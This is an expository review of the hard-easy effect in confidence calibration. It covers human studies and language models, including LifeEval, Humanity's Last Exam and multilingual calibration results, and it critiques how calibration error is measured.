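The same pattern can arise without any such bias. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued that random error in judgments can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence through regression toward the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

Suppose the true success rates are 50% on hard questions and 90% on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. The mean is 70%. If confidence moves half as much as accuracy around that mean, it averages 60% on the hard questions and 80% on the easy ones. The person is overconfident by 10 points on hard questions and underconfident by 10 points on easy ones, with no error on average. More generally, if confidence and accuracy have the same mean M, and confidence moves k points for each point of accuracy,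 then

$$\text{overconfidence} = (1-k)(M-\text{accuracy}).$$

This is positive where accuracy is below the mean and negative where it is above, for any sensitivity ratio k below 1. The example assumes k = 0.5.

Random error is enough to produce that value. Suppose someone always senses correctly whether their chance of success is 50% or 90%, but reports the wrong figure a quarter of the time. Their average reported confidence is ¾ × 50% + ¼ × 90% = 60% on hard questions and 80% on easy ones.

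When the same answers are sorted by reported confidence instead of difficulty, those reported at 90% are right 80% of the time, and those reported at 50% are right 60% of the time. The person now seems overconfident when most sure and underconfident when least sure. Erev and colleagues began from a similar conflict between two bodies of research. Studies that examined what people reported for given objective probabilities had generally found underconfidence, whereas calibration studies, which sort answers by reported confidence, had usually found overconfidence.

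Harvey (1997) objected that people who call overconfidence a regression artefact seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" than what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Although random error explains why the reports in the example are too close together, they are still wrong by 10 points on average in each group. A user who can tell hard questions from easy ones could replace the reports with 50% for hard questions and 90% for easy ones, and have the correct probability every time.

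### Trick questions

A third explanation is that the effect comes from how the questions are selected. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) propose in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people who don't know an answer infer it from a cue. For example, a German asked which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football league. Among pairs of large West German cities where only one had such a team, that city was the larger in 91% of cases. Someone who has learned this frequency from experience will report about 90% confidence and be right about 90% of the time, if the pairs are a fair sample of German cities.

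General-knowledge tests rarely sample questions fairly. Test writers like questions with surprising answers, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is, but almost everyone gets it wrong). Cues that work well in ordinary life therefore fail unusually often on these tests, but people stay as confident as their experience with those cues has taught them to be.

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 pairs. They also used 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students and a new random sample of 21 cities.

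| Experiment and questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points |
| First, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Second, general knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 points |
| Second, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 points |

Overconfidence nearly disappeared on the random pairs. To check whether the subject matter was responsible, the researchers picked 50 of the 300 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty. On this subset, the students were about as overconfident as they had been on general knowledge.

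On this theory, the hard-easy effect should disappear when researchers sample hard and easy questions in the same way, and should reverse when the easy set contains more trick questions than the hard one. Gigerenzer and colleagues found examples of both in earlier research. In one experiment, people identified letters with 64% accuracy after a short exposure and 77% after a long one, but their overconfidence was not significantly different from zero in either condition. In another study, people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of basketball games, which nobody can select in advance for having misleading results. They were more overconfident on the general-knowledge questions, although the predictions were harder.

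The theory also implies that people have some sense of how hard questions are. After each block of 50 questions, the Konstanz students estimated how many they had answered correctly. Their estimates were about one answer too low on general knowledge and about nine too low on the city pairs. The students got roughly nine more answers right per block on the city pairs but raised their estimates by only about one. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted the underestimate because they expected people to judge their total score by their experience of typical tests. Even so, these estimates are weak evidence that the students knew how hard each set was. In the second experiment, the estimates followed accuracy more closely, rising from 52% to 64%.

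Griffin and Tversky had a simpler objection. The random city pairs were easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone would predict less overconfidence on them. They also asked about American states, without selecting trick questions, and found overconfidence on topics where people were right only 49% to 68% of the time.

### Errors of method

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, separated the effects of question selection and difficulty by comparing 95 samples of selected questions with 35 samples that researchers had drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Among hard samples with the same average accuracy,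 65%, overconfidence was 10 points on selected questions and 5 points on random ones. Selection therefore explains a good part of the effect, and so does difficulty.

They argued that much of the remainder comes from measurement. One problem is that the confidence scale for two-option questions runs from 50% to 100%, so a person who is right half the time can't be underconfident, and a person who is always right can't be overconfident. Random errors near either end of the scale can go only one way, which pulls average confidence toward the middle.

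A second problem is that accuracy is used twice, both to measure difficulty and as the amount subtracted from confidence to calculate overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four groups that each have a true accuracy of 75% and an average confidence of 75%. If the groups happen to score 80%, 70%, 80% and 70% on a finite test, the low scorers appear overconfident by 5 points and the high scorers underconfident by 5. The correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is then −1, even though no group is actually biased.

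To remove the second problem, they adopted a method that Joshua Klayman and colleagues had published in 1999. It splits each sample of questions in two, then measures difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other. In Klayman's data on eight topics, the hard-easy effect was no longer significant after this correction. Juslin and colleagues applied the method to 17 random samples from their own laboratory, together with a statistical model of the errors at the ends of the scale. The slope in the table is the change in overconfidence for each point of accuracy, and it equals the sensitivity ratio minus 1.

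| Data | Slope | Equivalent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 95 selected samples | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 35 random samples | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| 17 random samples from their laboratory | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| The same, corrected for scale ends | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| The same, corrected for double use of accuracy | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| The same, with both corrections | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Juslin and colleagues concluded that the real effect is modest. But the 95% interval for the last slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one almost as large as the uncorrected slope for all 35 random samples. They advise caution because each correction depends on assumptions, and errors can accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another.

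Their case against a general bias toward overconfidence is stronger. Such a bias should also appear on fairly easy questions, but they found no study with randomly sampled questions and accuracy above 75% that showed significant overconfidence. Explanations based on a one-sided search for evidence also don't easily explain underconfidence. If people are overconfident because they look only for reasons why they are right, it is unclear why they would start looking for reasons why they are wrong once accuracy passes 75%.

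Researchers have not settled on one cause, but regression has become a common default explanation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* calls it the most parsimonious. Juslin and colleagues accept that one form of regression is a genuine effect that would reappear in new data. If average confidence is only loosely related to accuracy across topics, even when both are measured with unlimited questions, people will be reliably overconfident on the harder topics. Some of the confusion was also about terminology. Moore and Healy later distinguished overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, and found that the last was the most persistent.

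### Difficulty that the judge cannot see

Even a perfectly calibrated person with no random error will show a hard-easy effect if someone later sorts the questions by a difficulty the person could not see. Suppose 100 questions look equally hard to someone who gives 70% confidence on each and gets 70 right. Half are trick questions, of which the person gets 50% right, and the person gets 90% of the others right. A researcher who knows which are which will find 20 points of overconfidence on the trick questions and 20 points of underconfidence on the rest, even though the person could not have done better with the information available.

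Sorting answers by whether they turned out to be right is the extreme case. The 30 wrong answers have an accuracy of zero and a confidence of 70%, so the person is "overconfident" by 70 points on those and "underconfident" by 30 points on the 70 right answers. Anyone who is ever uncertain will look miscalibrated when their answers are sorted this way.

The earlier history and mathematics example had the same figures, but the model's error in that case was real, because anyone can tell a history question from a mathematics question by reading it. Multicalibration is limited to recognisable groups for the same reason.

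Many measures of difficulty fall between these cases. Labelling a question hard because most participants got it wrong picks out trick questions as well as visibly hard ones. The researchers in the Konstanz experiment also chose the matched city questions by how often students had answered them correctly, so the overconfidence on that subset could come entirely from sorting by results. They did show, as they had intended, that the subject matter was not the cause.

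A fair test therefore has to measure difficulty independently of the answers it scores. Researchers can do this by splitting the data, using other people's answers or calculating difficulty from the content of the question. The people answering must also be able to tell from the question how hard it is. A trick question stays hard when a second group answers it, but still looks easy to each of them. The 1980 experiment met the first condition by taking its population ratios from almanacs, but only partly met the second, because participants could not see the populations they were comparing. Some of their low sensitivity to difficulty may reflect missing information, and the rest a failure to use the information they had.

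One way to meet both conditions is to include the difficulty in the question. For example, questions in the LifeEval test for language models require a guess within 1 year or within 20 years of the true value.

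## The hard-easy effect in language models: the LifeEval experiment

Language models also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, a test in which the wording of each question shows how hard it is and official statistics give the true chance of a correct answer. Noam Michael, Daniel BenShushan, Jacob Bien and Don Moore introduced the test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026).

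The experiment tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on LifeEval and five existing question sets. Six were ordinary chat models, and five were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Results on six question sets

The models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, they gave a probability for every option, and the probability of the chosen option counted as their confidence. On HaluEval, the researchers supplied an answer, which was deliberately false about half the time, and the model estimated the probability that the answer was correct. "Accuracy" on HaluEval is therefore the share of supplied answers that were true, which was 52% for every model.

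The table gives simple averages over the eleven models. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Question set | Questions kept | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 points |
| SAT reading | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10.5 points |
| LSAT logic | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25.5 points |
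| LifeEval | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7.2 points |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | +16.8 points |

Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79% across all the sets. Weighting the rows above by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%, but the models are overconfident by 9 points either way.

Every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident on both SciQ and SAT reading, the two easiest sets. Average overconfidence was greatest on LSAT logic, but that average isn't representative because the models fell into two groups. Four got 95% to 97% of the questions right, and none was overconfident by more than 5 points. The other seven got 29% to 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points.

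These comparisons have the weaknesses that psychologists found in the early human studies. The same answers are used to measure both how hard a set is and how overconfident the models are, and the sets also differ in subject and format. Accuracy also doesn't fully predict which sets produce more overconfidence. The models were much more accurate on BoolQ than on LifeEval, but they were also more overconfident on BoolQ.

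Michael and colleagues preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance, and they list three departures from that plan. They scored LifeEval guesses by their true probability of success instead of marking them right or wrong. They ran OpenAI's o3 with more random sampling and a larger length limit than the other models because its settings required this. They also had to leave DeepSeek's models out of a comparison between stated confidence and output probabilities. That comparison had a more basic flaw, because a model that has just written "the answer should be C" will give the letter C a very high probability whether or not it is right. For the three models with usable data, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the output probabilities, and often slightly better.

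The researchers kept only questions that all eleven models had answered in a usable form, which cut the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86. The remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set. The researchers also dropped 54 replies such as "I'm not sure", for which the plan had no scoring rule. Dropping expressions of doubt could make models look more confident than they are, but 54 replies are too few to matter among tens of thousands.

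### How LifeEval works

Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The 808 questions cover different combinations of sex, age and permitted error, called the radius.

The true probability comes from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which gives the chance of dying within a year at every age, based on American death rates in 2022. Let a be the current age, k the guess and r the radius. If q_i is the chance that someone aged i dies before the next birthday, and S_i is the chance that someone aged a lives to age i, the guess is correct with probability

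$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

Each term is the chance of living to age i and then dying at that age. The table also gives the number of people still alive at each age out of 100,000 births, which makes the sum easy to calculate. If l_i is the number alive at age i, then S_i is l_i/l_a, and l_i − l_{i+1} people die at age i. As long as the range starts no earlier than the current age, the sum reduces to

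$$p = \frac{l_{k-r} - l_{k+r+1}}{l_a}.$$

Michael and colleagues illustrate the test with a man who has lived at least 25 years and a radius of 5. In their sample reply, the model guesses 78 and states 35% confidence. The guess is correct if he dies at any age from 73 to 83, so

$$p = \frac{l_{73} - l_{84}}{l_{25}} = \frac{64{,}379 - 35{,}557}{97{,}963} = 29.4\%.$$

He is still 83 on the day before his 84th birthday, so the formula subtracts the men who are alive at 84. The sample reply is overconfident by about 6 points.

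With the same guess, the true chance would be 8% for a radius of 1, 55% for a radius of 10 and 86% for a radius of 20. A better guess would also raise the chance. Male life expectancy at 25 is 76, but early deaths lower that average, and men most often die in their eighties. The best guess for a radius of 5 is 85, which has a 34.7% chance of being correct. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the best guess's chance of being correct, so this question has a difficulty of 0.653.

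### How confidence responds to difficulty

At the narrowest radius, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance was only 9.6%. At the widest, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. They were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 points on the easiest. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true chance rose by 82, giving a sensitivity ratio of 0.56. This is near the experts' ratio in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment, although the questions were too different for a close comparison.

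To compare models, Michael and colleagues calculated the slope of overconfidence on difficulty, which is the number of points by which overconfidence rises for each point of difficulty. The models' guesses were nearly as good as possible. The best guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 53%. The true chance of success therefore falls by about one point for each point of difficulty. If confidence falls by k points, then

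$$\text{slope} \approx 1 - k.$$

Here k plays the same role as the sensitivity ratio. A model would have a slope near 1 if its confidence did not change with difficulty, and near 0 if its confidence fell as much as its chance of success. In the table, the score is the average true chance of success, and the last column is the share of replies with strong signs that the model was recalling the life table.

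| Model | Type | Score | Confidence | ECE | Slope | Recalled table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 | 0% |
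| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 | 71.5% |

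The average slope was 0.732 for the chat models and 0.168 for the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 was about 80% confident on average however hard the question was. Its guesses were almost as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the large difference in calibration between the two models came from their confidence.

The slope can show errors that ECE does not. GPT-4o had a slightly lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence changed much less with difficulty. The fitted lines imply that on a question with at most a 10% chance of success, GPT-4o would be overconfident by about 33 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 19. On a question with a 95% chance, GPT-4o would be underconfident by about 18 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash overconfident by about 2. Subtracting 10 points from every confidence would correct much of Gemini 2.5 Flash's error, but subtracting a constant would not work for GPT-4o,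 because it is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The reasoning models' confidence also correlated more closely with the true chance of success (0.94 on average, against 0.48 for the chat models). The reasoning models gave more precise figures too, stating a multiple of 5% in 61% of their replies, against 91% for the chat models. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain errors of 25 points.

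It is less clear whether reasoning itself caused the difference. Michael and colleagues classified the models by how companies market them, and the labels don't match performance on the logic questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "chat" model, answered 97% of them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 got 42% and 45%. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chat models' average slope would be 0.84. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. Their slopes were 0.782 and 0.053.

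### What the design rules out

LifeEval largely avoids the problem of unseen difficulty because each question states the radius. The life table determines both difficulty and the true chance of success, so lucky or unlucky answers cannot create a false link between difficulty and overconfidence. No one selected the questions for being ones that models tend to get wrong.

Some of the effect could come from random errors near the ends of the confidence scale, as in the human studies. Michael and colleagues favour the regression explanation, but the slope alone can't show whether a model detects difficulty and reports it with noise, or doesn't take it into account at all. A model may also estimate roughly when people die but misjudge how widely the ages vary, which would make its probabilities wrong without affecting its guesses.

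A larger uncertainty is whether the best models estimated the probabilities or remembered the table, which is public and probably in their training data. A keyword search flagged 76% of the replies as possibly drawing on it, but many of these mentioned only general statistics. Michael and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, judge every reply. It found strong evidence of recall in 22% of them, weak evidence in 27% and none in 51%. For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the lowest slopes, it found strong evidence in more than 70% of replies.

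The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only the replies with no evidence of recall. The average slope was 0.728 for the chat models and 0.197 for the reasoning models. But only 45 of these replies came from DeepSeek-R1, 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 from o3, and o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence, with a slope of 0.177 on 692 replies. A model can therefore adjust its confidence well on this task without quoting the table, but one model is not enough to show that reasoning models generally do so.

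Michael and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to other tasks. LifeEval uses one type of question, and the answer is a probability distribution, which a model can use to judge how likely it is to be wrong. A model answering a chemistry question has no comparable guide.

### Earlier evidence of the effect

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. A year later, Michael and colleagues described their documentation of this hard-easy effect in AI as novel. They cite the earlier paper, but only as evidence that models are often poorly calibrated. LifeEval added a continuous scale of difficulty with known probabilities.

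Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on high-school, college and expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a test written by people who hold or are studying for a doctorate. When asked in the ordinary way for an answer and a confidence, GPT-4o got 95% of the high-school biology questions right, with an ECE of 3 points. On expert chemistry it got 35% right, with an ECE of 49 points. If nearly all of that 49-point error was overconfidence, GPT-4o's average confidence was only about 8 to 14 points lower on expert chemistry than on high-school biology, while its accuracy was 60 points lower.

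School level was an imperfect measure of difficulty for models. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 49% of the high-school physics questions right and 52% of the college ones. LifeEval avoids this problem because its measure of difficulty doesn't depend on what people find hard.

Xu and colleagues also found that confidence depends on when a model is asked for it. In their method, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. It answers the questions in a separate conversation. According to their results by subject, this lowered average ECE from 23 to 13 points for GPT-4o and from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet. (The paper's summary column has these two models' averages the wrong way round, so the 58% improvement it reports for GPT-4o is really Claude's. GPT-4o's was 43%.)

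The effect was much larger on two sets of 100 open-ended questions, one easy and one hard, which Xu and colleagues gave to GPT-4o.

| Question set | Method | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (easier) | Answer and confidence together | 74% | 77% |
| SimpleQA (harder) | Answer and confidence together | 31% | 87% |
| NaturalQuestions (easier) | Confidence without answering | 74% | 75% |
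| SimpleQA (harder) | Confidence without answering | 36% | 25% |

When GPT-4o answered and stated its confidence together, it was more confident on the harder set. When it estimated its score without answering, its confidence was 50 points lower on the harder set, a somewhat larger drop than in its accuracy. Xu and colleagues give an ECE of 6 points for the last row, which can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, which is 11 points here. But the averages alone show a large change in how GPT-4o responded to difficulty.

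The method of asking for confidence can also make models underconfident on easy questions. Llama 3 70B got 90% of the college biology questions right with either method, but its ECE rose from 1 point to 17 when it gave its confidence without answering. Some of the underconfidence in these experiments may therefore come from the method.

These results seem to conflict with LifeEval, where the models that reason before answering did best. This may be because reasoning about a LifeEval question includes reasoning about the probability itself, whereas working on a chemistry problem mainly produces arguments for one answer. That would also fit the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less well calibrated on logic problems after solving them.

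Xu and colleagues concluded that models respond less to difficulty than people do. They compared the models with the people in Moore and Healy's experiments but could not obtain the original questions, so some of the difference may come from using different questions. They also asked the models to answer as an expert or as a layperson. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laypeople, but their accuracy stayed about the same. This is further evidence that stated confidence can change independently of accuracy.

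In 2025, Yoo Yeon Sung and colleagues published *GRACE*, a benchmark for comparing the calibration of models and people. It varies difficulty by changing how much context a question provides. Michael and colleagues object that nobody knows how much easier each piece of context makes a question. A context-based test can show whether confidence rises as a question provides more context, but it doesn't provide a true probability to compare that confidence with.

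### Difficulty ratings on economics problems

Models may also fail to recognise difficulty before they attempt a problem. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics. In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings had a correlation of only −0.185 with accuracy.

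| Difficulty rating | Accuracy | Accuracy with an irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% |

The models' ratings singled out the hardest problems but hardly distinguished among the rest. The correlation may understate how well each model's ratings tracked its own chances of success, since pooling 38 models weakens the correlation if some models give higher ratings than others on all problems.

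Akimitsu also added to each problem a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on average, yet the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier. The difference in ratings is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the models clearly did not rate the problems as harder. Like the trick questions in the human studies, the passages make a problem harder without making it look harder.

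Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models had rated easiest. This is partly because 42% of the model-problem pairs in the group rated hardest had no correct answers even without the passage, so their accuracy could not fall. When Akimitsu excluded pairs with less than 50% accuracy, the pattern was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

Despite the title, the experiment collected difficulty ratings rather than stated confidence. A rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of success, so the ratings can show poor sensitivity to difficulty but not overconfidence.

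### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported low accuracy and poor calibration for the leading models of the time. They measured root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. It gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so it is at least as high as ECE with the same bins.

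When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched, calibration errors were typically above 80 points and accuracy was below 10%. By August 2025, the most accurate entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 25% accuracy and a calibration error of 50 points. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% accuracy and an error of 50 points on the leaderboard in February 2026, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% accuracy and an error of 46 points. In autumn 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 55% accuracy and an error of 39 points.

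Lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean models have become more cautious. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have an error of 85 points at 5% accuracy but only 35 points at 55% accuracy. The figures for the current top entry are compatible with an average confidence as high as 94%.

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. The models in the next two entries both got about 46% of the questions right, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the first model's average confidence was at most 67%. The second model's was probably much higher.

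The exam covers only the hard end of the scale, so it can't show a hard-easy effect by itself. Its questions are also a biased sample, because contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance on it if it was multiple-choice. For those models, this is close to selecting the answers that turned out to be wrong, which makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The bias should be weaker for later models, which played no part in the selection, so it may explain some of the improvement since launch.

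Errors in the questions and answer key add to the problem. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. The researchers also found that the models' confidence was strongly associated with these errors, so some answers originally counted as confident mistakes were probably correct. If confidence stayed the same, correcting the exam would reduce measured overconfidence by 7 to 10 points, which is well below the calibration errors of most models on the leaderboard.

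## Calibration across languages and dialects

People who use a language model in Swahili or Tamil usually get more wrong answers than people who use it in English. Most studies find that the model's confidence falls less than its accuracy, so it gives these users too little warning of the extra errors. The size of the calibration error varies widely between studies, and some of the largest published figures probably reflect answers in the wrong format or a mistake in calculating ECE.

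### From early question answering to current models

In 2022, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that two early multilingual models were poorly calibrated, especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) extended this research to question answering in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*. They trained five models on English questions only, then tested them on the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. On average, the models gave exactly the right answer to 68% of the questions in English and 44% in the other languages, while ECE rose from 7% to 18%, a larger proportional increase than in the share of wrong answers.

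Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error for mBERT, one of the five models. mBERT predicts where the answer starts and ends in a passage, and Yang and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each prediction. Fitting on English examples alone lowered average ECE from 16.4% to 6.3%, and fitting on examples from seven languages lowered it to 5.9%. They applied the same correction to every language, which could hardly have helped this much unless the errors were mostly in the same direction across languages.

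Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, made a much larger comparison, using eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU, with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages, and on Belebele, a reading test, with 400 questions in each of 122 language variants. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. The table shows the MMMLU results. AUROC, which Cacioli also used, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 50% as chance level.

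| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
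| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

ECE was higher outside English for every model except Olmo3, which was poorly calibrated in English too. The 95% intervals for English and non-English ECE overlap for Olmo3, Qwen3 and Phi. AUROC was lower outside English for all eight models, and only Olmo3's intervals overlap.

The ECE gap seems to depend on training. It was 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens (word fragments) in 29 languages, and 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. The wider range of languages may not be the only reason for the smaller gap, because Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text.

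Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA3, whose instruction training was mostly in English, was close to calibrated in English but underconfident in other languages, with average accuracy of 41.2% and average confidence of 34.5%. Aya, whose developers prioritized covering many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English, with average confidence of 77% and accuracy below 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to these training priorities, although the two models also differ in other ways.

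On Belebele, they found that LLaMA3 had lower Brier scores (a rank correlation of −0.59) and higher AUROC (0.66) in languages with a larger share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. They give no correlation for ECE, but the figures for individual languages suggest it would be weaker. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 2% in Lao, where it got a third of the questions right, and 30% in Japanese, where it got two thirds right. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so part of its correlation with web share may reflect lower accuracy in languages with less text.

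### Figures that cannot be right

LLaMA3's result in Chinese on MMMLU casts doubt on the ECE figures. Its accuracy was 23.1% and its average confidence 23.2%, yet its ECE was 41.9%, the worst of any language. Its Brier score of 19.6% was one of its best. Zhou and colleagues explain that accuracy in Chinese had fallen below the 25% expected from guessing. In their view, the Brier score improves when wrong answers have low confidence, while ECE measures mismatches within bins.

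That explanation is not enough. Let c_i be the confidence in answer i, and let o_i be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. By the same triangle inequality that makes pooling lower the measured error,

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |o_i - c_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (o_i - c_i)^2} \;=\; \sqrt{\text{Brier}}.$$

In Chinese, LLaMA3 was right 23.1% of the time. Its average confidence was 22.2% when it was right and 23.6% when it was wrong. The average absolute difference between its confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is therefore 0.231 × 0.778 + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.361, so ECE cannot be more than 36.1%, however the answers are binned.

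Other entries exceed the second limit. In Hindi, Mistral had an accuracy of 1.6%, a Brier score of 6.2% and an ECE of 39.8%, which is above the square root of the Brier score, about 25%. This Brier score must refer to the chosen answer alone, because with almost every answer wrong, an average over all four options could not be below about 12%. In the detailed results for six models, ten of the 90 combinations of model and language exceed the limit, all with accuracy below 14%.

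The most likely explanation is that the calculation gave every bin the same weight. Suppose nearly all answers have 20–30% confidence and are right about that often, while a few answers fall into each higher bin and are right 20% of the time. The errors in those higher bins then range from 15 to 75 points. With equal weights, these few answers could raise the average error to around 40 points, but weighting each bin by its number of answers would make their effect very small. Equal weights can also make the error too small. Aya's average confidence on MMMLU was at least 28 points above its accuracy, so its ECE must be at least 28%, but the reported averages are 24% to 26%.

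LLaMA3 is probably less well calibrated outside English, but not necessarily by a factor of five. Its average confidence and average accuracy differ by 2.5 points in English and by an average of 7.0 points in the other languages, and these differences are lower limits for the true ECE. AUROC and the Brier score use no bins, so they provide better evidence for the gap between English and the other languages.

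### Answers in the wrong format

Some of these models seem not to have chosen an option. Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, but Mistral got 0.1% in Bengali, DeepSeek 1.1% in Korean and Qwen2.5 2.0% in Yoruba. Accuracy this low suggests that the model's most probable next token was not an option letter, so the scoring counted it as wrong. On Belebele, LLaMA3 had 0.8% accuracy in Burmese and an ECE of 72.5%. The high ECE probably reflects confidence about how the text would continue rather than overconfidence about the answer.

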